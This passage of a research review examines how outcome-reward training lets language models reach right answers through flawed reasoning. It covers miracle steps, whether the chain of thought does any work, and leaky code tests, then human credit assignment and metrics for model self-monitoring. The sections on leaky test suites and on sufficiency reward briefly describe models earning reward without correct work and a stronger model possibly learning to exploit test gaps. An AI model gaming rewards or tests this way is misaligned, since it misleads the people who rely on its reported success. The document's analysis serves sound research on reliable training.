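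One of the base model's solutions shows what the stricter measure removes. The problem is to find the greatest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD for every rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, and this error alone would have given 960. It then called the diagonal *a* and put a corner at (a/2, a/2), which is too far from the centre by a factor of √2. This second error halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

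#### Squaring the gains with a flat flawed share

Ding and colleagues' finding that a constant 30% of right answers rest on flawed reasoning is compatible with Wen and colleagues' gains. If accuracy rises from 20% to 50% while that share stays the same, sound successes rise from 14% of attempts to 35%, and lucky ones rise from 6% to 15%. Training has then made the model better at reasoning, but its right answers are no more likely to be sound than before.

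That arithmetic explains gains at small K but not at K = 1,024. If 30% of each model's right answers on every problem had flawed reasoning, requiring sound reasoning would be roughly like giving each model 30% fewer attempts. The base model would still catch up, but it would need about 1.4 times as many attempts. For the gap to last, the base model's right answers on hard problems must have flawed reasoning far more often than the trained model's. Wen and colleagues found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose during their training run, though slowly. After 180 steps, success rates were near 100% on most of the easier training problems, but a substantial part of the right answers still had flawed reasoning.

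The gap could also come from a judge that wrongly rejects the base model's sound solutions. The judge's instructions listed missing steps as an error, so if the base model writes more tersely, the judge may have been harsher on it. Wrongly accepting flawed solutions would not produce the gap, because it would help the base model, which needs only one such mistake in 1,024 attempts to get credit for a problem. Requiring three verdicts to agree doesn't remove a bias that all three share. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, which makes a large bias less likely, but the result still rests mainly on one pair of models and two short competitions.

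#### The dispute since then

Other evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite work on AceReason-Nemotron, a model for mathematics and code, whose developers found significant gains even in ordinary Pass@K up to 1,024. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities when a model practises simple skills it can already manage and then combines them into longer chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

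*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the loss at large K as real and locates it in problems the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training can commit the model to one approach and eliminate others that would sometimes have worked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum for problems the base model never solves, which give standard RLVR nothing to reinforce. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the question as debated.

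Part of the disagreement is about what "new ability" means. A model that raises its chance of sound reasoning from one in a thousand to one in two has gained something valuable, even if the base model could have produced the same proof by chance. Yue and colleagues did not show that the base model's rare successes were sound, nor did Wen and colleagues show that the base model could not have produced the trained model's reasoning. A fairer test would use new problems whose answers are hard to guess and check by hand the few sound solutions that decide the score at large K.

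### Miracle steps

Mang and colleagues asked why bad reasoning so often leads to right answers. Four annotators studied how a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with outcome reward solved problems from four mathematics benchmarks, and sorted the flaws in its solutions into six types.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, which happens not to matter | 34 |
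| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Checks n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct result after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and it is | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

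These flaws vary in seriousness. A teacher might forgive a missing check on x = 0, but cancelling the 6s is a method that gives the wrong answer for almost any other fraction. In a miracle step, the written reasoning doesn't produce the answer at all. Wen and colleagues reproduce an example in which Qwen2.5-32B was asked for a distance inside a tetrahedron. It wrote a wrong volume formula and a matrix with wrong entries, evaluated neither, and then stated the correct answer, 104.

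To test whether the model could reach answers without writing any reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it reply with only the answer and collected its 64 most likely replies. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems where its reasoning had other types of flaw.

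Mang and colleagues think memorisation is the most likely explanation. The problem and its answer were in the text used earlier to train the model, which recalls the answer when its derivation fails. They argue that the problems aren't simple, since the model solves fewer than 20% of them on a single attempt even with written reasoning, and that blind guessing is unlikely because the answers include formulas, intervals and functions as well as numbers. They also argue against crude estimation, because it should make the model do much worse on the benchmark with the most varied answers, and the model doesn't.

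None of this proves memorisation, and Mang and colleagues call the link correlational. A list of 64 replies gives a model many chances to include the right answer, and a model can do some calculation without writing it down. It may also narrow the possibilities by recognising the type of problem, even if it hasn't seen that exact one. A natural test would use problems written after the model's training data ended. If miracle steps come mostly from memory, they should be rare on those problems.

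The distinction matters for training because fresh problems would remove memorised answers, but not answers the model computes internally or estimates from the form of the question.

### Whether the written reasoning did any work

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) introduces two tests that do not require a judge to assess each step.

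Causal importance asks whether cutting the reasoning short changes the answer. The researchers stop the chain after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its original answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full chain of T tokens, and average the difference over all the stopping points:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution has two outcomes, "this answer" and "any other answer". If a model gives its answer 90% probability from the first token and 95% at the end, the score is about 0.007 bits, so the reasoning hardly mattered. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the chain and 95% for the second, the score is about 0.36 bits.

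Sufficiency measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain, then show the remaining text to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if both readings lead to the same answer and 0 otherwise. This test is lenient because a good reader can fill in missing steps, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

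Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. Causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 in 18 tasks. In one task, which involves a series of operations on a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate grids.

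To see whether the reasoning helped at all, they trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and was better by about 5 points on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points better. So the chain of thought seems not to have helped on the low-scoring tasks, much as Jia and Mu found with corrupted steps on easy arithmetic problems.

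The exception was tasks on which training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, where both measures reliably rose. A plausible reason is that a gain that large requires a method the model could not carry out without writing down the steps, so its answer has to depend on them. The evidence is better for sufficiency, whose gains were clearly correlated with gains in accuracy across the 40 tasks (a rank correlation of 0.57). For causal importance, the correlation was only 0.17 and not significant.

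Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out its reasoning as if teaching a student. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate that reasoning, without the final answers, before starting reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance ended near 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without any examples, and sufficiency ended near 0.65, compared with below 0.1. Accuracy rose from around 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. Two or eight examples were enough to keep sufficiency from collapsing.

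The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the two scores to the reward:

reward = outcome + α × sufficiency

or the same with causal importance and its own weight. A weight of 1 worked best for both. Rewarding either property generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone. One obvious way to cheat is to repeat the question inside the reasoning, so that a reader no longer needs it. Sufficiency still rose when the researchers removed such paraphrases before scoring. On tasks that the model could hardly ever solve, the extra reward did not reliably help it find answers.

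Neither test measures soundness. The pupil's solution with two sign errors could do well on both, because any reader would get 7 from 10 − x = 6 − 3 and the pupil needed the written lines to reach the answer. Conversely, a valid derivation that the model didn't use would score low on causal importance. The two tests are best used alongside a check of the steps, to tell whether those steps influenced the answer.

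### Wrong programs that pass the tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured how often weak tests reward wrong programs during training, and what harm this does. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model was trained on 250 MBPP tasks, five times with the original tests as the reward and five with the much larger set of extra tests. The main comparison was preregistered, meaning its plan was fixed in advance.

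Of the programs rewarded under the original tests, 2,821 failed the extra ones. A detailed audit of all of them found that 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of the extra tests or the way they ran. Some tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a particular convention or ran out of time. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the audit identified more such cases. Counting every failure as a bug would have roughly doubled the number of wrong programs. Unlike the main comparison, this part of the study was exploratory. In two other small models, the share of failing programs that were wrong was 45% and 63%.

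The wrong programs clustered on particular tasks, which could be identified before training with a check that took little compute. The check sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured the share of those passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This rate predicted which tasks would produce undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On flagged tasks, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest.

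The weaker tests did little damage to the model. On held-out tasks, the model rewarded by the better tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead, and the results rule out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow during training, even in runs twice as long with the two other models. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that weak tests rewarded existing errors rather than causing new ones. However, the models were small and the runs were short, and a stronger model might learn to look for gaps in the tests.

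## How people tell a good decision from a lucky one

In contrasting models with people, Karpathy assumes that people review their solution after solving a problem and credit only the parts that deserve it. Psychologists have tested parts of this ability, mostly on simple tasks where the experimenter knows the true cause of each success and failure. These tasks are very different from reviewing a page of mathematics, but they show how people judge a choice separately from its result, and where they fail to.

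Much of this research uses a distinction that Nelson and Narens (1990) drew in their work on how people judge their own memories. They divided thinking into an object level, which carries out a task, and a meta level, which holds a rough model of how the task is going. In monitoring, information passes from the object level to the meta level, as when a student learning French vocabulary senses that a word hasn't stuck. In control, the meta level changes what the object level does, as when the student decides to study that word again.

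Judging what one knows and acting on that judgement can fail independently. A student may know exactly which words need more practice and still spend the evening on the easy ones, or may plan the evening carefully around a mistaken belief about which words they have learned. Learning from a success in the way Karpathy describes requires judging accurately what caused it and then using that judgement to decide what to learn.

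### Deciding what an outcome is evidence of

A bad result is weak evidence against a choice if something else may have caused it. *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people take this into account when they learn. Participants imagined they were mining for gold and repeatedly chose between two mines, each of which gave either gold or rocks. Hidden agents could sometimes intervene to produce a bad result or a good one.

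Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine on its own yields rocks 30% of the time, and that a thief replaces whatever it yields with rocks 30% of the time. Rocks then turn up 51% of the time, and the thief has intervened in 59% of those cases. Only the other 41% are evidence about the mine, so a rational miner who finds rocks should lower their estimate of the mine's value only about two fifths as much as they would without the thief. Gold can come only from the mine, so the miner should give it full weight. In two experiments, with 80 and 255 people, participants learned less from an outcome, good or bad, when a hidden agent was likely to have caused it.

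People can understand what caused a result without using that knowledge in their choices. *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* (2020) gave a similar task to children, adolescents and adults, and found that children blamed or credited the hidden agent more often than the older participants. Yet according to *The hidden agent of decision making*, an account by the same researchers, the children's choices fitted a simple learning rule that ignored the agent, while adolescents and adults gave less weight to results the agent could explain. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the children showed monitoring when they judged the agent's role, but didn't use those judgments for control of their choices. They may also have been too unsure of their explanations to act on them.

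An outcome can also depend on how well a person physically carries out a decision. A tennis player who loses a point may have aimed at the wrong spot, or aimed well and mishit the ball. McDougle, Boggess and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Credit assignment in movement-dependent reinforcement learning* by having people choose repeatedly between two targets for points worth money. At any moment, one target paid more often and the other paid larger amounts, but their average payoffs were equal.

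One group of 20 people chose between targets by pressing a key, and knew they had no influence over whether a target paid. Another 20 chose by reaching for a target with their hand out of sight, while a cursor showed where the reach had supposedly ended. They believed each miss was due to their own bad aim, but the experimenters had fixed the hits and misses in advance and moved the cursor to match when necessary. The key-press group strongly preferred the target that paid more often, whereas the reaching group preferred the one with larger prizes. A third group of 20, who reached without seeing a cursor, had no clear preference.

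McDougle and colleagues explained the reversal with a standard learning rule. After each trial, the learner changes the estimated value V of the chosen target by

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward and α is a learning rate, which can differ between hits and misses. If a target seems to be worth 50 points and a miss pays nothing, a learning rate of 0.4 lowers the estimate to 30, while a rate of 0.05 lowers it only to 47.5. The rate that best fitted the reaching group's misses was low, so misses barely counted against a target and large prizes on hits dominated. Learning rates for hits were similar in all the groups.

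Discounting a bad throw is sensible in everyday life, but here it was a mistake, because the misses depended on the target rather than the hand. In a second experiment, with ten people in each group, McDougle and colleagues told some of the reachers that the result had nothing to do with where their hand landed. Those reachers still favoured the larger prizes, so the mistake was not deliberate. People with degeneration of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to correct movements, behaved much the same whether they reached or pressed keys. People who seem to be reviewing causes carefully may therefore be responding automatically to the sight of a missed target, which an experimenter can fake.

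It is harder to work out which part of a single action produced the result. *Credit Assignment during Movement Reinforcement Learning* (Dam, Kording and Wei, 2013) describes an experiment in which 16 people tried to draw 50 invisible curves, with 25 attempts at each. The only feedback after each attempt was a sum of money, up to 50 cents. For half of the participants, an error in the curve's direction reduced the sum four times as much as an error in its curvature, and for the other half the reverse was true.

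Both groups learned which property mattered more. When direction carried the larger weight, direction errors shrank with a decay constant of 3.3 attempts and curvature errors with a constant of 8.1 (a smaller constant means faster correction). With the weights reversed, the constants were 11.8 for direction and 3.7 for curvature. The best attempt at each curve earned 45.6 cents on average.

So people can learn from one number per attempt by varying what they do and comparing the scores. The task made this easy, because participants had only two properties to sort out and received a graded score rather than a pass or fail. They also corrected mainly the errors that the score penalised. When direction had little effect on the score, much of the direction error remained after 25 attempts, even though their earnings had stopped rising.

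### Weighing feedback by prior confidence

A dart player who feels the dart slip knows the throw will miss, so the miss gives no reason to change aim. A miss after a throw that felt perfect is more informative, because it suggests that the aim was wrong. Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*. Forty people had to learn an unknown time interval by pressing a button after a tone. After each press, they marked how early or late they thought they had been and how confident they were in that estimate, and then they saw their actual error.

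Suppose a participant believes the right interval is 1.2 seconds, aims for it, and senses that the press came 0.1 seconds later than intended, at 1.3. The feedback shows that the press was 0.3 seconds later than the correct time. If the participant sensed the press accurately, the true interval is 1.0 seconds, so the belief should move by 0.2. Someone who ignored the delay in the press would move it by 0.3 and overshoot. Someone unsure of when the press came should move it by less than 0.2, since a longer delay than they sensed could account for part of the remaining error.

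Frömer and colleagues built a simulated learner that makes this correction and weighs it by confidence. It outperformed a learner given only the average accuracy of its predictions and one that used feedback alone. Consistent with this, human participants' predictions matched their actual errors more closely when they were confident, and people whose confidence tracked the accuracy of their predictions improved more during the session. Frömer and colleagues call this tracking "confidence calibration", but it measures whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy, not whether people who are 80% sure are right 80% of the time.

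The participants with better tracking improved more, but they were not better at the task overall. This makes it less likely that the measure simply reflected skill, although some other trait, such as attentiveness, could still explain both the tracking and the improvement. Brain recordings add some support. A well-known electrical response to disappointing feedback was larger when a result was worse than the participant had just predicted. Once the analysis accounted for that prediction, the raw size of the error had no detectable effect on the response.

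### Confidence in place of feedback

A radiologist may not learn for months, if ever, whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour. When people don't know the outcome, they can still use their confidence as a substitute. In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) had 29 people judge which way a faint striped patch was tilted and rate their confidence each time, without ever telling them whether they were right. During training, the contrast they needed to reach about 80% accuracy fell from 8.6% to 7.7%. They improved only on the orientation they had practised, and the improvement was still there ten weeks later.

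To explain how anyone could improve without feedback, Guggenmos and colleagues proposed a rule in which confidence plays the part of reward:

Δw = η · (c − c̄) · E · A

Here w is the strength of the link between a detector for some orientation and one of the two possible answers, E is the detector's activity, and A is the activity behind that answer. The person's current confidence is c, the running average of recent confidence is c̄, and η is a learning rate. Links that contributed to a choice become stronger when the person feels surer than usual and weaker when they feel less sure.

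Under this rule, a lucky guess gets no credit because it comes with low confidence. But a confident mistake strengthens the wrong links as much as a confident right answer strengthens the right ones, so the method depends on people judging their own accuracy well. In this experiment, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, from close to chance at the low end. Activity in brain areas that respond to reward also followed the rule's confidence signal, more strongly in people who learned more. But the experimenters didn't manipulate participants' confidence, so practice alone may have made them better at seeing the patches and more confident as a result.

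If confidence does replace feedback, people with better monitoring should learn more when they get no feedback. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018) tested this in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*. They asked 65 people to judge which of two circles contained more dots. In one session of 600 trials, a shape appeared before each pair of circles. One shape predicted that the left circle had more dots and another predicted the right, each correctly 75% of the time, while a third predicted neither. Participants had to work out what each shape predicted without being told whether their judgements were right.

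In a separate session, the participants rated their confidence after every judgement. Hainguerlot and colleagues used these ratings to compute metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from the wrong ones, relative to how well that person does the task. A value of 1 means a person's confidence reflects all the information behind their judgements. The 35 people who identified all three shapes averaged 0.97, and the other 30 averaged 0.76.

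That gap only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), but it remained after controlling for memory and initial accuracy. The knowledge was also useful. People who identified the shapes were right 80% of the time when a shape pointed to the correct circle and 66% when it pointed to the wrong one. The others were right about 70% of the time in both cases.

### Judging a decision by its result

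Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 medical decisions to rate, some identical except for how they turned out. The students rated decisions more highly when the outcome was good. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated one part of the experiment with 692 people after publishing their plan. They described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decides to go ahead. Half the participants read that the operation succeeded, and half read that it failed.

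On the simplest reading, the operation is a good bet. The man can expect 10 more years without it, while a 92% chance of 15 more years gives him an expected 13.8, with less pain as well. Participants rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The decision-maker knew the same things whether the operation succeeded or failed, but the average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference between success and failure ratings was 1.36 points when the physician had decided and 0.86 when the patient had.

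Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count in judging a decision, and even they gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure, 1.71 against 0.96. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, with an average answer of about 4.3 out of 5, so they were not breaking their own standard. Telling them about the bias might not change their minds.

They are partly right. When a judge can't see how someone reached a decision, the result is legitimate evidence about the decision. In the invented table of 100 attempts, for example, successes are far more likely than failures to rest on sound reasoning. Once the judge can see the reasoning and the odds, the result adds no further evidence. The participants knew the odds of surviving the operation, although some may have assumed that a physician knew more than was in the description. Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario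 and had no group that rated the decision without being told an outcome, so their results don't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

Professionals with strong reasons to judge well make a similar mistake. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied when coaches in the NBA, the top American basketball league, change their starting line-ups. A one-point loss and a one-point win are nearly equal evidence of how good a team is. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price writes that teams that narrowly won and teams that narrowly lost had nearly identical records over the five games before and after. Yet in data from over 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU News, in *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, reports a larger gap, with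 coaches changing the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The two accounts may define a close game differently.

Free throws by the opposing team are a cleaner test because a coach has almost no influence over whether they go in. According to Price, when opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters for the next game. This effect is tiny, but there should be no effect at all. BYU News reports that the economists estimate hasty changes cause a team to lose about one extra game per season.

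Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same jump between narrow wins and narrow losses in the NBA, in women's and college basketball, and in American football's NFL, although the jump has weakened over time. Some coaches may know that a narrow loss means little, and change the line-up to satisfy an owner who thinks otherwise. In that case the outcome bias is the owner's, but the team still abandons a sound plan.

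### Misplaced credit and blame

Outcome bias affects how people judge a decision, but people also misjudge what caused the outcome. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had 66 people play a version of whack-a-mole on a tablet, with 800 milliseconds to hit each mole. The game switched without warning, after 28 trials on average, between rewarding hits close to the mole's centre and giving rewards at random. After each result, players said whether skill or chance was deciding the rewards. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

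Players' mistakes tended to favour themselves, as they credited success to skill and blamed failure on chance. To explain a failure, a player has to know whether the hit was good enough to earn a reward. A game of skill rewards hits near the centre but not those near the edge, so a missing reward suggests a random stretch only when the hit was near the centre. Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model to the answers of 51 players, leaving out those who did no better than chance or never varied their confidence ratings. In the best-fitting model, players expected rewards for hits up to almost twice as far from the centre as the game allowed.

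A player who thinks the zone is larger than it is mistakes many poor hits for good ones and concludes that the game must be random. When Okamoto and colleagues simulated players who knew the true zone, much of the bias disappeared. The players' confidence was least reliable after failures of skill, when they were too sure that chance was to blame. A player who blames chance for a poor hit has no reason to aim more carefully, so the bias keeps players from learning from their failures.

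People can credit a success to something they have been told is irrelevant. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) told 504 people that an option's colour affected its chance of paying out and that its position, left or right, did not. Everyone had to pass a quiz on this before starting. The researchers then looked at trials in which neither colour on offer had appeared in the previous trial, so the previous result was irrelevant to the choice. People chose the same position again 47% to 48% of the time after a reward, and 43% to 44% of the time after no reward.

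Practice didn't reduce the effect, which by this measure grew when another 158 people did 600 trials over three days. It also appeared when position mattered instead of colour, and it was stronger in people with less working memory. The error is small, because people still chose mostly by colour, but those who gave more weight to position chose worse and earned less. People seem to give irrelevant details some credit for a success, as GRPO does more strongly with the irrelevant tokens in a successful rollout.

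### A specification for a learner

The evidence from people suggests that any learner trying to learn from its successes without repeating choices that worked only by luck should first judge the decision on what was known beforehand, then find the cause of the result, and only then update.

A decision should be judged before its result is known, or by someone who doesn't know the result, because people are bad at ignoring a result they have seen, even when they want to. Some scientific journals avoid this problem with Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before there are any findings. When the judge already knows the result, it may help to show them the reasoning behind the decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite experiments in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias.

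Finding the cause of a result requires a prediction to compare it with. Frömer and colleagues' participants recorded their predictions after acting and before seeing feedback, which made it possible to distinguish a slip in execution from a wrong belief. People can make this distinction for simple actions, but they often overestimate how well they acted, as the whack-a-mole players did. A learner should therefore estimate its ability from an independently checked record of its past attempts.

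A learner should change only what it has diagnosed as the cause, and change it less when the diagnosis is uncertain. This requirement is separate from making the diagnosis, since children in the hidden-agent study could name the cause but did not learn from it, and adults in the study by Ben-Artzi and colleagues passed the quiz but still credited the wrong feature.

Under this scheme, a lucky success is still useful as evidence about the world. Suppose that in Nakayashiki's invoice task, one tool has succeeded in 60 of 100 logged runs and the other in 90 of 100. An agent that picks the worse tool and succeeds should raise its estimate of that tool's success rate from 60% to 60.4%, but become less likely to choose it.

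## Testing whether a model knows which of its answers are sound

Researchers can measure how good a model's judgement is before training the model on it. In an early test, Kadavath et al. (2022) showed that language models can tell the questions they answer correctly from those they get wrong. Most later tests also compare a model's confidence with whether its answer was right. Finding lucky successes instead requires comparing right answers that rest on sound reasoning with right answers that don't.

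### Running the test

1. Collect several attempts by the model at each task in a varied set.

2. Elicit a judgement of each attempt. The simplest is stated confidence, such as a number from 0 to 100. Another is a yes/no verdict, such as an offer to withdraw the answer. A third is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict success or failure from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. (A written critique contains more information but is harder to score.)

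3. Label each attempt, either by whether the answer is right or by whether the reasoning is sound.

4. Compare the judgements with the labels, computing calibration and discrimination separately. A probe needs fresh tasks for this step, because it may have memorised the ones it was trained on.

A model's stated confidence in an answer can disagree with a probe of its activations. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a problem on which Qwen2.5-3B used 30 instead of 7 for the days in a week, answered 7,800 instead of 1,820, and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. A probe gave this attempt an error score of 0.932, compared with 0.004 for a correct attempt that the model also rated 5 out of 5. However, a probe shows only that the activations contain information about errors, which the model may not use.

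### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Suppose a model states 95% on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% on another 50, of which 25 are right. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the error is 12.5 points.

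Discrimination is how well confidence separates good attempts from bad ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones have 70 and 50. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

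A model can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 54% of the time and always states 54% confidence, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. If the same model instead states 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 but its calibration is very poor. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that confidence clustered at 93–95% whether or not answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.57.

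AUROC also depends on how good the model is at the task. Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory, which Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe as a way to isolate monitoring from task performance and from a general tendency to be confident. Suppose a model has to label claims true or false. Its ability at the task is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

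The hit rate is the share of true claims the model labels true, the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims it labels true, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2.

In the simplest version of the theory, each claim produces some amount of evidence for or against it. The direction of the evidence decides the answer, and its strength sets the confidence. If confidence reflected all of that evidence, a d′ of 2 would produce an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose the observed AUROC is only 0.66, which is what a d′ of 1 would produce. The model then has a meta-d′ of 1, because meta-d′ is the task ability that would account for the confidence ratings if they used all the evidence. The M-ratio is

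M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1/2 = 0.5

The M-ratio measures metacognitive efficiency, which Hainguerlot and colleagues measured in people. Three models that are right 69%, 84% and 93% of the time, all with an M-ratio of 1, would have AUROCs of 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90. The third model's AUROC would be highest only because it is better at the task, so ranking the models by AUROC alone would overstate its self-knowledge relative to the others.

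The M-ratio can't be used to test whether a model knows which of its right answers are sound, because d′ can't be computed without wrong answers. That test has to use AUROC.

### Scoring confidence against soundness

Suppose that two models both produced the 100 attempts in the earlier invented table but judge them differently. Each model rates its confidence in each attempt as high or low.

| Attempts | Number | High confidence from model A | High confidence from model B |
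|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound | 36 | 30 | 36 |
| Right, lucky | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong, sound | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong, unsound | 42 | 5 | 0 |
| **AUROC, right against wrong** | | **0.86** | **0.79** |
| **AUROC, sound against lucky, right answers only** | | **0.50** | **1.00** |

Model A does well on the usual test. Its high-confidence answers are right 90% of the time and its low-confidence answers 18% of the time. If it states those percentages as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But it gives high confidence to five sixths of the sound successes and the same share of the lucky ones, so its confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

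Model B identifies sound reasoning perfectly but scores lower on the usual test, because that test counts its low confidence in the 18 lucky successes as mistakes. Anyone using the test to choose between the models would therefore pick the other one, which can't distinguish lucky successes from sound reasoning.

A model's confidence can even be worse than chance at separating sound answers from lucky ones. If model A were very confident in memorised answers, it might give high confidence to 17 of the lucky successes and 28 of the sound ones. Its AUROC would still be 0.86 for right against wrong answers, but 0.42 for sound against lucky ones.

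Restricting the test to right answers also matters. Scoring model A's confidence against soundness over all 100 attempts gives a seemingly good AUROC of 0.71, but that score comes entirely from recognising wrong answers, most of which are unsound.

The soundness labels need as much care here as when measuring what share of right answers have flawed reasoning. The judge should not see the model's confidence, and a person should check its verdicts. The test also needs many right answers. The margin of error on an AUROC near 0.5 is about ±0.16 with 36 sound and 18 lucky answers, and about ±0.06 with 300 and 150.

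Some recent studies come close to this test. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a form of confidence with flaws in the reasoning. Like Yu and colleagues, the researchers cut each chain of thought short and make the model answer at once. If the model usually gives the same answer before any reasoning as it does after the full chain, they call this premature confidence. The method measures the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the model could itself report the problem. Early confidence can also accompany good reasoning on an easy question.

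*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) grades the reasoning in a model's most confident attempts, and shows two that reach the same correct answer but receive very different grades. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests a model on the facts behind its answer. The model chooses between two candidates and separately answers a question about each of two relevant facts. One DeepSeek model answered both questions correctly for only 62% of its right choices. The other 38% were not all lucky, since one fact can be enough to rule out the wrong candidate. The model's average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong choices.

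### A battery of monitoring tests

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 524 questions to 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They covered six areas, such as learning invented words, comparing numbers and understanding other people's beliefs. In five of the areas, the model answered each question, then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. The main score is the withdraw delta:

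Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

For a yes/no verdict like this, AUROC is (1 + Δ)/2. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average Δ of 39.4 percentage points, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.70.

Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. Five others, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, although every answer was right in four of the five areas. On the six trick questions, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, and kept and bet on all six.

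In Cacioli's study, accuracy and monitoring were close to unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and average delta. Cacioli nevertheless describes the two rankings as largely inverted. GLM-5 ranked first in accuracy and ninth in monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth in accuracy and second in monitoring. The classifications of individual models are also fragile, because each model was asked each question only once, and moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

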